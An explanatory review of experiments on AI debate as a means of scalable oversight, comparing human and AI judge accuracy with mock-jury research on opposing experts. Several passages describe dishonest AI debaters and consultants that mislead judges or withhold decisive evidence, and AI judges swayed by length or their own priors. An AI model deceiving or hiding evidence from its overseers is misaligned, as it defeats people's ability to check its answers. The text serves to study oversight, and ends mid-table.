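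The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each of their ten developments in science and technology, with one correct and one incorrect statement in each pair. They also wrote a true and a false general position on each development, and made sure that about half the judges in each condition started out believing the false one.

In one example, the false general position is that supersonic aircraft have never existed. One pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. In the correct statement, the policy restricted an existing market, and in the incorrect one, it concerned exploratory research. A judge who believes that supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the incorrect statement, even without knowing anything about American policy.

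Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, debated each pair for three rounds. Each turn was at most 100 words, so the judge read no more than about 600 words. The debaters knew more about the subject than the judge and were presumably better at arguing about it, but they had no text that the judge lacked. Consultancies also lasted three rounds, with a single copy as the consultant.

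Debaters also had to stay consistent with the general position behind their statement. In the supersonic example, the dishonest debater had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. Carro and colleagues added this rule because developers train models to be truthful, and without the rule the two debaters might have ended up saying the same thing in different words. But the rule probably made the judge's task easier. A debater free to choose its own strategy could defend a small falsehood without also having to defend a large one that a judge might recognise.

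Judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. This improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

### How much of the improvement could be guessing?

Some of the 16-point improvement may not reflect learning, because the judges started below chance, at 41.3%. Guessing again at random could have raised their accuracy by almost nine points.

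The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one with the number who moved the other way. The test relies on the two numbers being about equal if debate has no effect on accuracy, but they would not be equal when most judges are wrong at first and then guess again. If all 92 judges had tossed a coin after the debate, about 27 of the 54 wrong answers would have become right and 19 of the 38 right answers wrong, a net improvement of eight. The real net improvement was 15, so guessing could account for about half of it.

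The final figure of 57.6% is also uncertain. With 92 judges, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so the results from this group alone do not rule out that judges were at chance after reading the debate.

The low starting accuracy of 41.3% was probably due at least partly to chance. Judges in the other four conditions were right between 50% and 52% of the time before they saw any arguments, as expected when half of them start with a false general belief. If 92 people each tossed a coin, the share of heads would differ from 50% by at least as much as 41.3% does about one time in eight.

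There is a good case on the other side. People who have learned nothing usually repeat their first answer, so it is extreme to assume that everyone guesses afresh. Carro and colleagues stress that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, and that consultancy did not produce a similar improvement.

Their other conditions provide stronger support. Two more groups of judges did the same task as the 92 single judges, reading a debate and answering again on their own, before discussing the question with either other people or two AI models. This table gives the smallest numbers of judges that fit the published percentages.

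| Condition | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no discussion afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Neither of the two additional groups improved significantly by itself, but combining them with the first group gives a more believable estimate of debate's effect. The combined 324 judges started close to 50%, so guessing again would hardly have changed their accuracy. They finished at 58.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 64%. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but by about ten points rather than 16. Carro and colleagues did not plan this combined comparison, so it is a check on their main result, not a replacement for it.

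The advantage over consultancy is less certain. A significant improvement in one group and no significant change in another do not prove that the two groups differ. Judges finished nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. Including all 324 debate judges narrows it only to between −2 and +22, because just 80 people judged consultancies. Comparing improvements instead of final scores would make debate look better but bring back the problem of the low start.

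The answer key is also open to doubt, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no domain expert verified them. If some statements are as debatable as some of the official answers in QuALITY, judges may have reasoned well and still received no credit. That also makes it hard to say what score a perfect judge would get.

For these reasons, the result is best read as moderate evidence that a short debate helps members of the public a little on an unfamiliar subject. Even in the combined figures, they chose the wrong statement about four times in ten.

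### Why did debate help less than it did with hidden texts?

Comparing the 84% and 88% from the successful hidden-text experiments directly with 70% and 59% is not quite fair, because the judges did not all start from the same accuracy. We can instead compare the share of the judges' original mistakes that debate removed. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges were wrong 40% of the time alone and 12% of the time with a debate, so debate removed 70% of the mistakes. It removed 19% on COVID-19 claims and 20% in the three combined groups of Carro and colleagues. The figure for Khan and colleagues is approximate, because the judges who worked alone answered different questions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

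One probable cause is the kind of evidence debaters can offer. A verified quotation may settle a question about a story, but on a scientific question both debaters can cite genuine studies that support opposite answers. To choose between them, a judge may need to know which study used the better method, and non-experts lack that sort of knowledge.

Judges' existing beliefs probably matter as well. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change what they already believe. They offer this to explain why their AI judges benefited less than those of Khan and colleagues, but it also fits the results with human judges. On COVID-19 claims, the more confident judges had been in a wrong answer, the less often debate corrected it. In the experiment on technology, judges who started with low confidence improved by about four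 points more than those who started with high confidence, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

The people who judged debates about unfamiliar technology also read just one debate each and lacked the experience or training of the judges in the successful hidden-text experiments. None of the experiments gave the same people both kinds of question, so these results don't show how much of the difference between them is due to the judges and how much to the subject.

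Debate's lead over consultancy varied much less than its effect on the judges' original mistakes.

| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 58% | 49% | 9 points |

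The close agreement is partly a coincidence, since some of these figures are quite uncertain, and there are exceptions. In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. The lead on climate claims was also apparently smaller. Still, a fairly stable lead makes sense if the second debater helps mainly by stopping a dishonest adviser from misleading the judge. The second debater can do that even on subjects where the judge learns little from the debate.

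In both experiments on real subjects, the judges lacked knowledge of the subject and had to weigh competing claims, but they did not have to follow a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the content was specialised, and that this limits how far the results apply to the complex tasks for which people most need help with oversight. A person who can decide between two short arguments about supersonic aircraft may still be unable to tell whether a computer program contains an error.

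### How AI judges compare

AI judges often already know the answers to factual questions like these. Carro and colleagues gave the debates about technology to several models, most of which started at about 85% accuracy or higher, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the human judges. Rahman and colleagues raised this to 78.5% by giving the model the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants and letting the debaters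 see them. We cannot infer from this improvement whether people with those beliefs would judge better if debaters knew more about them.

On subjects that require more reasoning, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate gave AI judges little benefit over judging alone, but in later work on code, logic and mathematics, debate compared more favourably with consultancy. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, judgments on logic puzzles with a Gemini model were 10.8 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (95% interval 5.0 to 17.5). The benefit seems to depend on the debaters' ability. Carro and colleagues cite related work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

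Elasky and Nakasako tested what happens when neither debater has the right answer. They had two AI models propose solutions to programming problems and argue for them before an AI judge, which decided whether the solutions were correct. On problems where both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time with debate and 62% of the time with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. The human judges of stories, COVID-19 claims and unfamiliar technology never faced this problem, because the experimenters always gave one side the correct answer.

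## How well do jurors decide between opposing experts?

Jurors who hear opposing experts, like the judges in AI debates, must decide which side to believe about a subject they have not studied. Experiments with mock jurors (people who decide a simulated case) suggest that jurors notice some simple flaws in an expert's research but miss subtler ones. Hearing an opposing expert often makes them trust both experts less, without helping them tell whose evidence is better.

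Jurors often have to choose between opposing experts. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 American civil trials. Experts testified in 86% of them, with an average of nearly four experts per trial. Opposing experts often came from the same general field.

### Goldman's two-expert problem

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can have good reason to believe one over the other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to settle the dispute, and cannot become an expert in time. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help, but most of them are unavailable when the two experts are copies of one AI model that argue in writing.

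| Goldman's source of evidence | Two experts in court | Two copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | Available | Available |
| Whether other experts agree | Sometimes available | Missing, unless the debaters can cite other people's work |
| Credentials and other experts' opinions of them | Available, and often different | The same for both |
| Interests and biases | Sometimes different | The same for both, if each gains by winning |
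| Track record | Rarely available | The same for both |

The judge of such a debate therefore has to rely mainly on the arguments, which Goldman considers hard to use. Many of an expert's statements are what he calls esoteric, meaning a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice also struggles to tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when the other expert denies that it does.

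In what Goldman calls direct justification, a novice accepts an argument's conclusion because they can see that the premises are true and support it. The verified quotations in hidden-text experiments make this easier.

In indirect justification, the novice looks at how well each expert argues. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, the novice can infer that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, even without being able to check the answers. Goldman regards this as real but inconclusive evidence. He trusts the speed and smoothness of the answers much less, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are.

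The indirect inference does not work the same way when the debaters are copies of one model. Neither copy knows more than the other, so a better performance cannot be a sign of greater expertise. It is evidence about the answer only if the correct answer is easier to defend, which Irving and colleagues assumed when they proposed debate. Jurors can use differences between experts even if that assumption is false.

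### Would more experts help?

One obvious response to a disagreement is to ask more experts and count how many take each side. Goldman shows mathematically why this can fail. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that an expert X believes H. This multiplies the novice's odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert Y also believes H, the odds are multiplied again, by

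P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. X's belief is then twice as likely if H is true, so a novice who started at 50% confidence in H moves to 67%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds double again and the novice moves to 80%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 67%. The same is true if Y agrees with X only some of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

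If someone asks ten more copies of a model to settle a debate, the copies are likely to share many of the same mistakes, so ten matching answers are worth less than the answers of ten independent experts. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's general principle that extra opinions add nothing when they are not independent, and argues that the mathematical argument for it rests on an assumption Goldman is not entitled to make. But Coady agrees that just counting experts is often a bad idea.

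Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence novices have. People who cannot predict an eclipse can still see on the day whether the astronomer was right. But he acknowledges that a juror has no chance to check how often each witness has been right before. He concludes that novices have some ability to judge experts but often have little evidence to use. A more pessimistic objection is that using evidence such as track records and credentials well already takes expertise. For example, a person may need to understand a field to know how much a credential in it is worth.

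### Credentials and complicated testimony

Cooper and colleagues tested when jurors rely on an expert's credentials. They recruited 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, aged 22 to 75, and showed them a one-hour video of a civil trial based on real cases. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. A biochemist testified that PCBs could have caused his cancer, and an epidemiologist testified for the company.

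The researchers made four versions of the biochemist's testimony. In two, he had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, and in the other two he had studied at little-known institutions and published much less. With each set of credentials, he testified either in everyday language, saying for example that PCBs caused liver disease in animals, or in technical language, with terms such as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the everyday and technical versions conveyed the same information. The company's expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

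| Biochemist's language | Biochemist's credentials | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Moderate | 64% | 49% |
| Everyday | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Everyday | Moderate | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials made the biochemist much more convincing to jurors when he spoke technically, but did not help him when he spoke plainly. Moderate credentials appeared to work better with plain testimony, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors judge testimony by its content if they can follow it, and otherwise rely on the expert's credentials.

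Each group had only 12 to 16 jurors, and the verdicts are weaker evidence than the published p-value would indicate. Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but the juror counts that best fit those percentages, 11 of 12 and 10 of 16, give p = .18 on the same test. The difference in the probability ratings is larger and better supports their conclusion.

Jurors may be right to rely on credentials, which are one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. An expert with a long research record may well be more reliable than one without. The experiment had no correct verdict, so the results show what influenced the jurors but not whether it misled them.

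Jurors also consider an expert's motives. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments in which mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who testified often and for high fees. This effect, too, was most likely when the testimony was complex. In a debate between two copies of a model, the judge has no credentials or fees to compare. This removes some misleading clues, but also some useful ones for a judge who cannot follow the arguments.

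### Do jurors notice flawed research?

Expert testimony often depends on a scientific study, so researchers have tested whether jurors notice flaws planted in the study. In one experiment, 223 Californians eligible for jury service read a 16-page summary of a child sexual abuse trial. A psychologist testified for the defence about his research into whether suggestive questions distort children's memories. In his study, 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up, and an interviewer then asked them about it.

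In the sound version of the study, half the children answered suggestive questions and half answered neutral ones. The interviewer did not know what result the researchers expected. Other jurors read about a study with one of three flaws:

- The control group was missing. Every child answered suggestive questions, so there was nothing to compare their answers with.
- The study had a confound, which is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The suggestive questions were all about minor details of the check-up, and the neutral ones were all about its main events.
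- The interviewer knew what the researchers expected to find and could have influenced the children's answers. Psychologists call this experimenter bias.

Jurors rated the study lower than the sound version only when it had no control group. The confound and the interviewer's knowledge of the expected result made no significant difference, although most jurors had taken in the relevant facts. When asked to choose between two descriptions of the study, 86% of those who read about the confounded version correctly identified which children had answered questions about minor details. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% knew that the interviewer had been told what result to expect. Jurors apparently remembered these facts without seeing why they mattered. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because ratings of these two flawed versions also did not differ significantly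 from ratings of the version without a control group.

An earlier experiment with a different case gave similar results. The jurors read about a sexual harassment lawsuit in which an expert described research into how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. They rated both the research and the expert lower when the study had no control group, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias. In other work, the only jurors who noticed even a missing control group were those with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy tasks that require a lot of thought.

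In both experiments that tested all three flaws, jurors reached similar verdicts whether the research was sound or flawed. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports a similar gap between ratings and verdicts. People eligible for jury service rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on an expert's clinical intuition, but this difference did not consistently affect their verdicts. They also rated one kind of intuition-based testimony as stronger than another, although neither had better scientific support.

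This gap does not necessarily mean that jurors reasoned badly. In an abuse case, they also weigh evidence from the child, the defendant and the police, so they may reasonably think that one study about memory should not decide the verdict. An AI debate judge has less other evidence to rely on, so failing to recognise a bad argument is more likely to lead to the wrong answer.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

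If jurors miss a flaw on their own, an opposing expert might point it out. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this kind of safeguard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), its main decision on when courts should admit scientific evidence. Hearing an opposing expert could make jurors more sensitive to quality, so that they believe sound evidence more often and flawed evidence less often. Or it could make them more sceptical of expert evidence, whatever its quality.

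The invented figures below illustrate the difference. A juror is right when they believe an expert whose study is sound or disbelieve one whose study is flawed.

| Jurors | Believe an expert with a sound study | Believe an expert with a flawed study | Right when 50% of studies are sound | Right when 80% of studies are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing an opposing expert | 70% | 60% | 55% | 64% |
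| After becoming more sceptical | 50% | 40% | 55% | 52% |
| After becoming more sensitive | 80% | 30% | 75% | 78% |

The sceptical jurors believe fewer flawed studies than before, but they also reject more sound ones. Their accuracy stays the same when half the studies are sound and falls when most are. It would rise if most studies were flawed, but only because the experts would usually deserve distrust. In an experiment with only flawed studies, scepticism would look like sensitivity, so experimenters have to include sound studies too.

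Researchers used a written trial transcript to test whether an opposing expert makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of research. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research. Jurors heard either no opposing expert, a prosecution expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. If the opposing expert had made jurors more sensitive, convictions should have risen most when the defence's research was flawed. Instead, jurors convicted more often whenever the prosecution had an expert, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the prosecution expert discussed its methods. The researchers concluded that opposing testimony had made jurors sceptical of all the experts. The only sign of greater sensitivity was a weak one in jurors' ratings of the research when the opposing expert focused on its methods.

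Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reached the same conclusion with a simulated murder trial. She also tested changes meant to make opposing testimony more useful, such as correcting for the influence of credentials. She thought these changes were promising but needed more research.

Opposing testimony sometimes helps jurors. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, the prosecution presented invalid testimony about matching hairs, and a defence expert taught the jurors about the evidence. Cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, may also help. In *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence*, Austin and Kovera (2015) report a benefit when the flaw is a missing control group, the simplest of those described above. A psychologist who reviews this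 research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that opposing experts and cross-examination help jurors see flaws only some of the time.

The difference between sensitivity and scepticism also helps explain the results of AI debate experiments. Judges became more accurate after debates about COVID-19 claims, so they must have learned something about which side was right. If the debates had only made them distrust both debaters, they would have kept their first answers. But scepticism may account for part of debate's advantage over a single consultant. Judges changed their first answer less often after a debate than after a consultant argued against it, whether that answer was right or wrong, which is what would happen if debate made them more reluctant to change their minds.

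### The jury experiment closest to AI debate

Most mock-jury experiments have no correct verdict. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had two experts give conflicting testimony and made one expert's research clearly stronger. They counted a verdict as "scientifically accurate" if it agreed with the expert whose research was stronger. This measure is closer to a debate judge's accuracy than most measures in jury research, although a scientifically accurate verdict is not the same as a legally correct one.

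The researchers measured people's need for cognition several weeks in advance and recruited those with high or low scores. Every participant heard a lawyer question the experts about matters such as their credentials. Half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research. Participants gave a verdict alone, discussed the case as a jury, and then gave a second verdict.

Individually, participants were more accurate when they had heard about the flaws in the research, and people with a high need for cognition were more accurate than others. Salerno and colleagues attribute both effects to sensitivity, since these participants saw a larger difference in quality between the two experts. Here, criticism of the weaker side helped people choose between the experts instead of making them distrust both.

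The earlier failures may therefore have depended partly on how jurors heard the criticism. In this experiment a lawyer questioned the weaker expert about specific flaws, while in the experiments that found only scepticism the criticism came from a rival expert who also gave their own testimony. Debaters combine these roles, since each presents a case and attacks the other's. The experiments also differed in their cases, participants and measures, so this explanation is only a possibility.

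### How often do trial judges and juries agree?

Researchers can't check real verdicts against a known correct answer, so they have compared juries with the trial judges who heard the same evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges in more than 3,500 criminal cases how they would have decided without a jury. The judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, with both favoring conviction in 64% and acquittal in 14%. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% of cases and harsher in only 3%. These figures count a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

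*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg et al., 2005) repeated part of Kalven and Zeisel's study with newer trials and found nearly the same rate of agreement. Kalven and Zeisel also found that juries disagreed with trial judges no more often when the evidence was difficult. This suggests that jurors do not lose track of complicated cases, but it does not show how often they are right.

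Trial judges and juries would sometimes agree even if their decisions were unrelated. Judges would have convicted in 83% of Kalven and Zeisel's cases, and juries convicted in 67%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33, or about 61% of cases. They actually agreed in 78%, so they clearly responded to some of the same things. But the same misleading evidence, such as a mistaken expert's testimony, could have led both to the wrong verdict.

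The rate at which trial judges and juries agree puts an upper limit on their accuracy. When they disagree about whether to convict, at most one of them can be right, so with 78% agreement, their average accuracy can be no higher than 78% plus half of the remaining 22%, or 89%. The agreement rate sets no useful lower limit, because it doesn't show how many of the shared verdicts were correct.

Treating the trial judge's decision as the right answer would be especially risky when a case depends on science. In one experiment, researchers described an expert's study to American judges and asked whether they would allow it in court. The judges were no more likely to admit a sound study than a flawed one. They would have admitted the sound version 17% of the time, the version with no control group 11%, the version with a confound 17%, and the version with experimenter bias 24%. Legal training does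 not make someone an expert on research methods, so a trial judge may know little more about them than the jurors do.

A trial judge and a jury can disagree even when both understand the evidence. Both can think that a defendant is probably guilty but disagree about whether the remaining doubt is reasonable. Most of the criminal cases in these studies also did not depend on a choice between opposing experts, so even a reliable measure of the jury's accuracy would be little evidence of how well jurors make that choice.

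### How a trial differs from an AI debate

Researchers running AI debate experiments can measure accuracy directly because they know, or think they know, the right answer. They also have exactly one debater defend it. In court, both experts may be wrong, or each may be right about part of the question. Jurors also have a legal rule to follow when they cannot decide. In an ordinary civil case, the person suing has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, so distrust of both experts tends to favour the defendant. Equal distrust of two AI debaters should leave the judge's credence unchanged.

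Jurors usually hear testimony once, while a debate judge can reread the arguments. Participants in written mock trials can reread too, which may make them better at spotting flaws than real jurors. However, one comparison of written and videotaped trials found that expert testimony about eyewitnesses had much the same effect in both. In most AI debates, each side can also reply directly to the other. Expert witnesses answer lawyers' questions and do not normally question each other, so one expert can leave the other's best point unanswered. The video in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues had no cross-examination, though cross-examination might have made the technical testimony easier to judge.

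Each side in a trial chooses its own experts, who can differ in knowledge, honesty and skill at explaining. A side with a very weak case may struggle to find a respected expert to support it, and jurors can learn something from that. An AI debate experiment supplies an equally capable advocate for the wrong answer, however implausible, so the judge cannot treat a fluent opposing case as a sign that the question is open. On the other hand, the better side in such a debate will not lose simply because it could not afford a good expert.

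Jurors also decide together, while most human judges in AI debate experiments decide alone. Discussion lets a juror who has noticed a flaw explain it to the others, but it can also spread a bad reason for believing an expert. Salerno and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an expert's gender influenced mock jurors only after they had discussed the case.

In their own experiment, Salerno and colleagues recorded whether jurors' comments were about the quality of the research or about the experts themselves, including their credentials. They tested two competing predictions, that talk about credentials would distract a jury from the research, or that it would help jurors who already favoured the stronger expert to persuade the rest. The results supported the second prediction. The more these jurors talked about the experts, relative to the research, the more likely their jury was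 to reach the scientifically accurate verdict. The researchers did not assign people to make particular comments, so other differences between the juries could explain part of this result. But it suggests that jurors who had recognised the better research sometimes persuaded others with reasons that had little to do with it.

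## Why do judges pick the wrong debater?

In the hidden-text experiments, human judges most often picked the wrong debater because the honest one had left out useful evidence. Judges also overlooked good arguments, trusted mistaken hunches and ended debates too soon. So far, more persuasive debaters have made AI judges more accurate, and limited evidence suggests the same is true for human judges. The problem is harder when an argument is so long that even the honest debater cannot find what is wrong with it.

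### What went wrong in debates about stories

Michael and colleagues reread every debate and consultancy between people that ended in a wrong verdict, and tagged each with its likely causes. Khan and colleagues did the same for the 161 wrong human judgments in their main test, where AI models argued. The table shows how often the researchers found each cause among the wrong verdicts. A dash means the cause could not apply or the researchers had no tag for it.

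| Cause | Michael: debates | Michael: consultancies | Khan: debates | Khan: consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out useful evidence | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
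| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% | – | – |
| Question or answer key was faulty | 13% | 4% | – | – |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because one verdict can have several causes. For example, a debate could get three tags if the judge followed a hunch and ended it after one round, before the honest debater had used the best quotation. The wrongly judged debates in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 2.4 tags.

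These percentages come from small samples. Those from Michael and colleagues are consistent with 24 wrongly judged debates, so 46% is 11 debates and 25% is six. Those from Khan and colleagues are consistent with about 57 wrong verdicts on debates, but several judges could read the same transcript in static debates, so one badly argued debate may have produced several of those verdicts.

The researchers also knew the right answer and could search the whole story, which made it easier to find a quotation that the honest debater should have used. And they tagged only the debates that judges got wrong. If honest debaters also left out useful evidence in half of the 130 debates that judges got right, missing evidence would be about equally common in both groups and would not explain the mistakes. The 46% therefore does not mean that better use of evidence would have prevented 46% of the mistakes.

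Still, both teams found the same leading cause. Khan and colleagues report that the honest debater often did not use a quotation from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved something the dishonest debater had said. Sometimes the honest debater just repeated an earlier quotation. Missing quotations would matter a great deal to judges who depend on them. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the earlier trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

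### When the judge is at fault

In about three-eighths of the misjudged debates between people, the honest debater made a clear argument but the judge did not take it in. The two studies agree less about intuition. Michael and colleagues attributed 29% of the wrong verdicts to it, while Khan and colleagues attributed only 5%. Human debaters may have played on judges' expectations better than GPT-4-Turbo did, or the two teams may have applied the "intuition" label differently.

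A judge who decides after the opening statements has heard both cases but no replies, which are the main protection that debate offers. In another 8% of the misjudged debates, the judge switched sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Together, these two kinds of early ending account for a third of the mistakes. But we don't know how many judges stopped just as early and were right, and the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study gained little or nothing from extra rounds.

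Judges also punished lies, which sometimes led them to pick the wrong debater. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to penalise lying heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This habit can mislead judges because honest debaters also say false things. They sometimes misread the story, and in at least one debate the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A dishonest debater could also persuade the judge that a true statement was a lie. In two of the 24 misjudged debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it.

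### Why consultants are harder to catch

In over half of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never obtained the decisive evidence because the consultant, who knew where it was, avoided it. The same was true of 74% of the wrong verdicts with AI consultants, but it rarely happens in debate.

Judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates, even though human consultants revealed more of the story through quotations (an average of 5.8%, compared with 3.5% for human debaters). They made more mistakes because a dishonest consultant chose which parts they saw.

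Asking questions helped judges only some of the time. Khan and colleagues point out that when a judge asks for any passage that counts against the consultant's answer and the consultant offers none, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is honest and has none to show or is dishonest and hiding one. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce the passage, so the judge can learn something when no passage appears. That inference depends on how well the opponent searched, which is why an honest debater who misses evidence does so much damage to the judge's decision.

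### Does speaking last help?

In some debates, both debaters write each speech without seeing the other's. In others, one speaks after the other and can answer what the first has just said. The debater who speaks second in every round also has the last word.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats with an AI judge. Four AI models debated 145 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by a statistically significant margin in five of the six model pairings.

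Second speakers may have won partly because of the position they defended, and not only because they spoke second. The first speaker chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the first speaker's own usual answer. The models often switched to the position that this imaginary judge would like. But the researchers told the real AI judge to be objective and gave it no such views. If the real judge leaned towards the debaters' usual answers, first speakers often defended the side it leaned against.

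This result is about AI judges and does not show that people have the same bias. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. The software randomly assigned each debater an answer to defend, so speaking order could not favour the correct answer overall, though it could still have contributed to individual mistakes.

Khan and colleagues had debaters write simultaneously and tested instead whether judges prefer an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Human judges showed little such preference after reading a debate and a stronger one when they had no arguments to read. AI judges sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped only the labels A and B, and the weakest model did so most often.

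### Style and apparent belief

Style seems to have caused few of the human judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues tagged 13% of the misjudged debates (three) as decided on superficial behaviour and 8% (two) as decided by rhetoric. These figures may be low more because the debaters rarely relied on style than because the judges resisted it. When Liu and colleagues added manipulative rhetoric, human judges shifted towards the side that used it.

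AI judges are also sensitive to length. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer the longer arguments even when they were not better. The researchers therefore set strict word limits for the debates that people judged. In their survey, 56% of the human judges said longer arguments made judging easier, but this does not show whether length affected their accuracy.

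Carro and colleagues also asked whether AI debaters argue better for positions they appear to believe. The researchers treated a model's answer as its belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. Debaters won more often when defending these positions than when arguing against them. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

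A simpler explanation may be that the AI judge favored the side it already agreed with. It tended to choose the same side of a question no matter who defended it, with about 85% agreement across repeated debates. If the judge and the debaters had similar opinions, a debater arguing for its own apparent belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. That would produce the same result even if sincerity made no difference to the arguments.

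In a separate comparison, another AI model, GPT-5-chat, read pairs of arguments by the same debater without knowing which one matched the debater's apparent belief. It usually rated the argument against that belief as clearer and more relevant, so the arguments that looked better on their own were not the ones that won debates. None of this measures accuracy, because the questions had no right answers. No person judged the debates.

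### Do better debaters make judging easier?

If missing evidence is the main cause of wrong verdicts, more skilled honest debaters should help. But more skilled dishonest debaters should also be better at misleading the judge, so whether verdicts improve depends on which side gains more.

Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 AI debaters built from four language models. They strengthened some debaters by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, and others by having a model criticise and revise the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Each pair of debaters argued both sides of every question, so neither gained from having the easier answer.

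The researchers then turned the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the probability that debater 1 wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings each win half of their debates against each other. A debater rated 100 points higher than the opponent wins 64% of the time. A rating measures only how often a debater convinces the judge, so nobody needs to know the correct answers to calculate it.

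Khan and colleagues did know the answers, however, so they could also give each debater one rating for when it was honest and another for when it was dishonest. The honest rating was higher, and the gap between the two was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. These invented ratings show what that means when a model debates a copy of itself:

| Model | Rating when honest | Rating when dishonest | Gap | Expected share of correct verdicts |
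|---|---|---|---|---|
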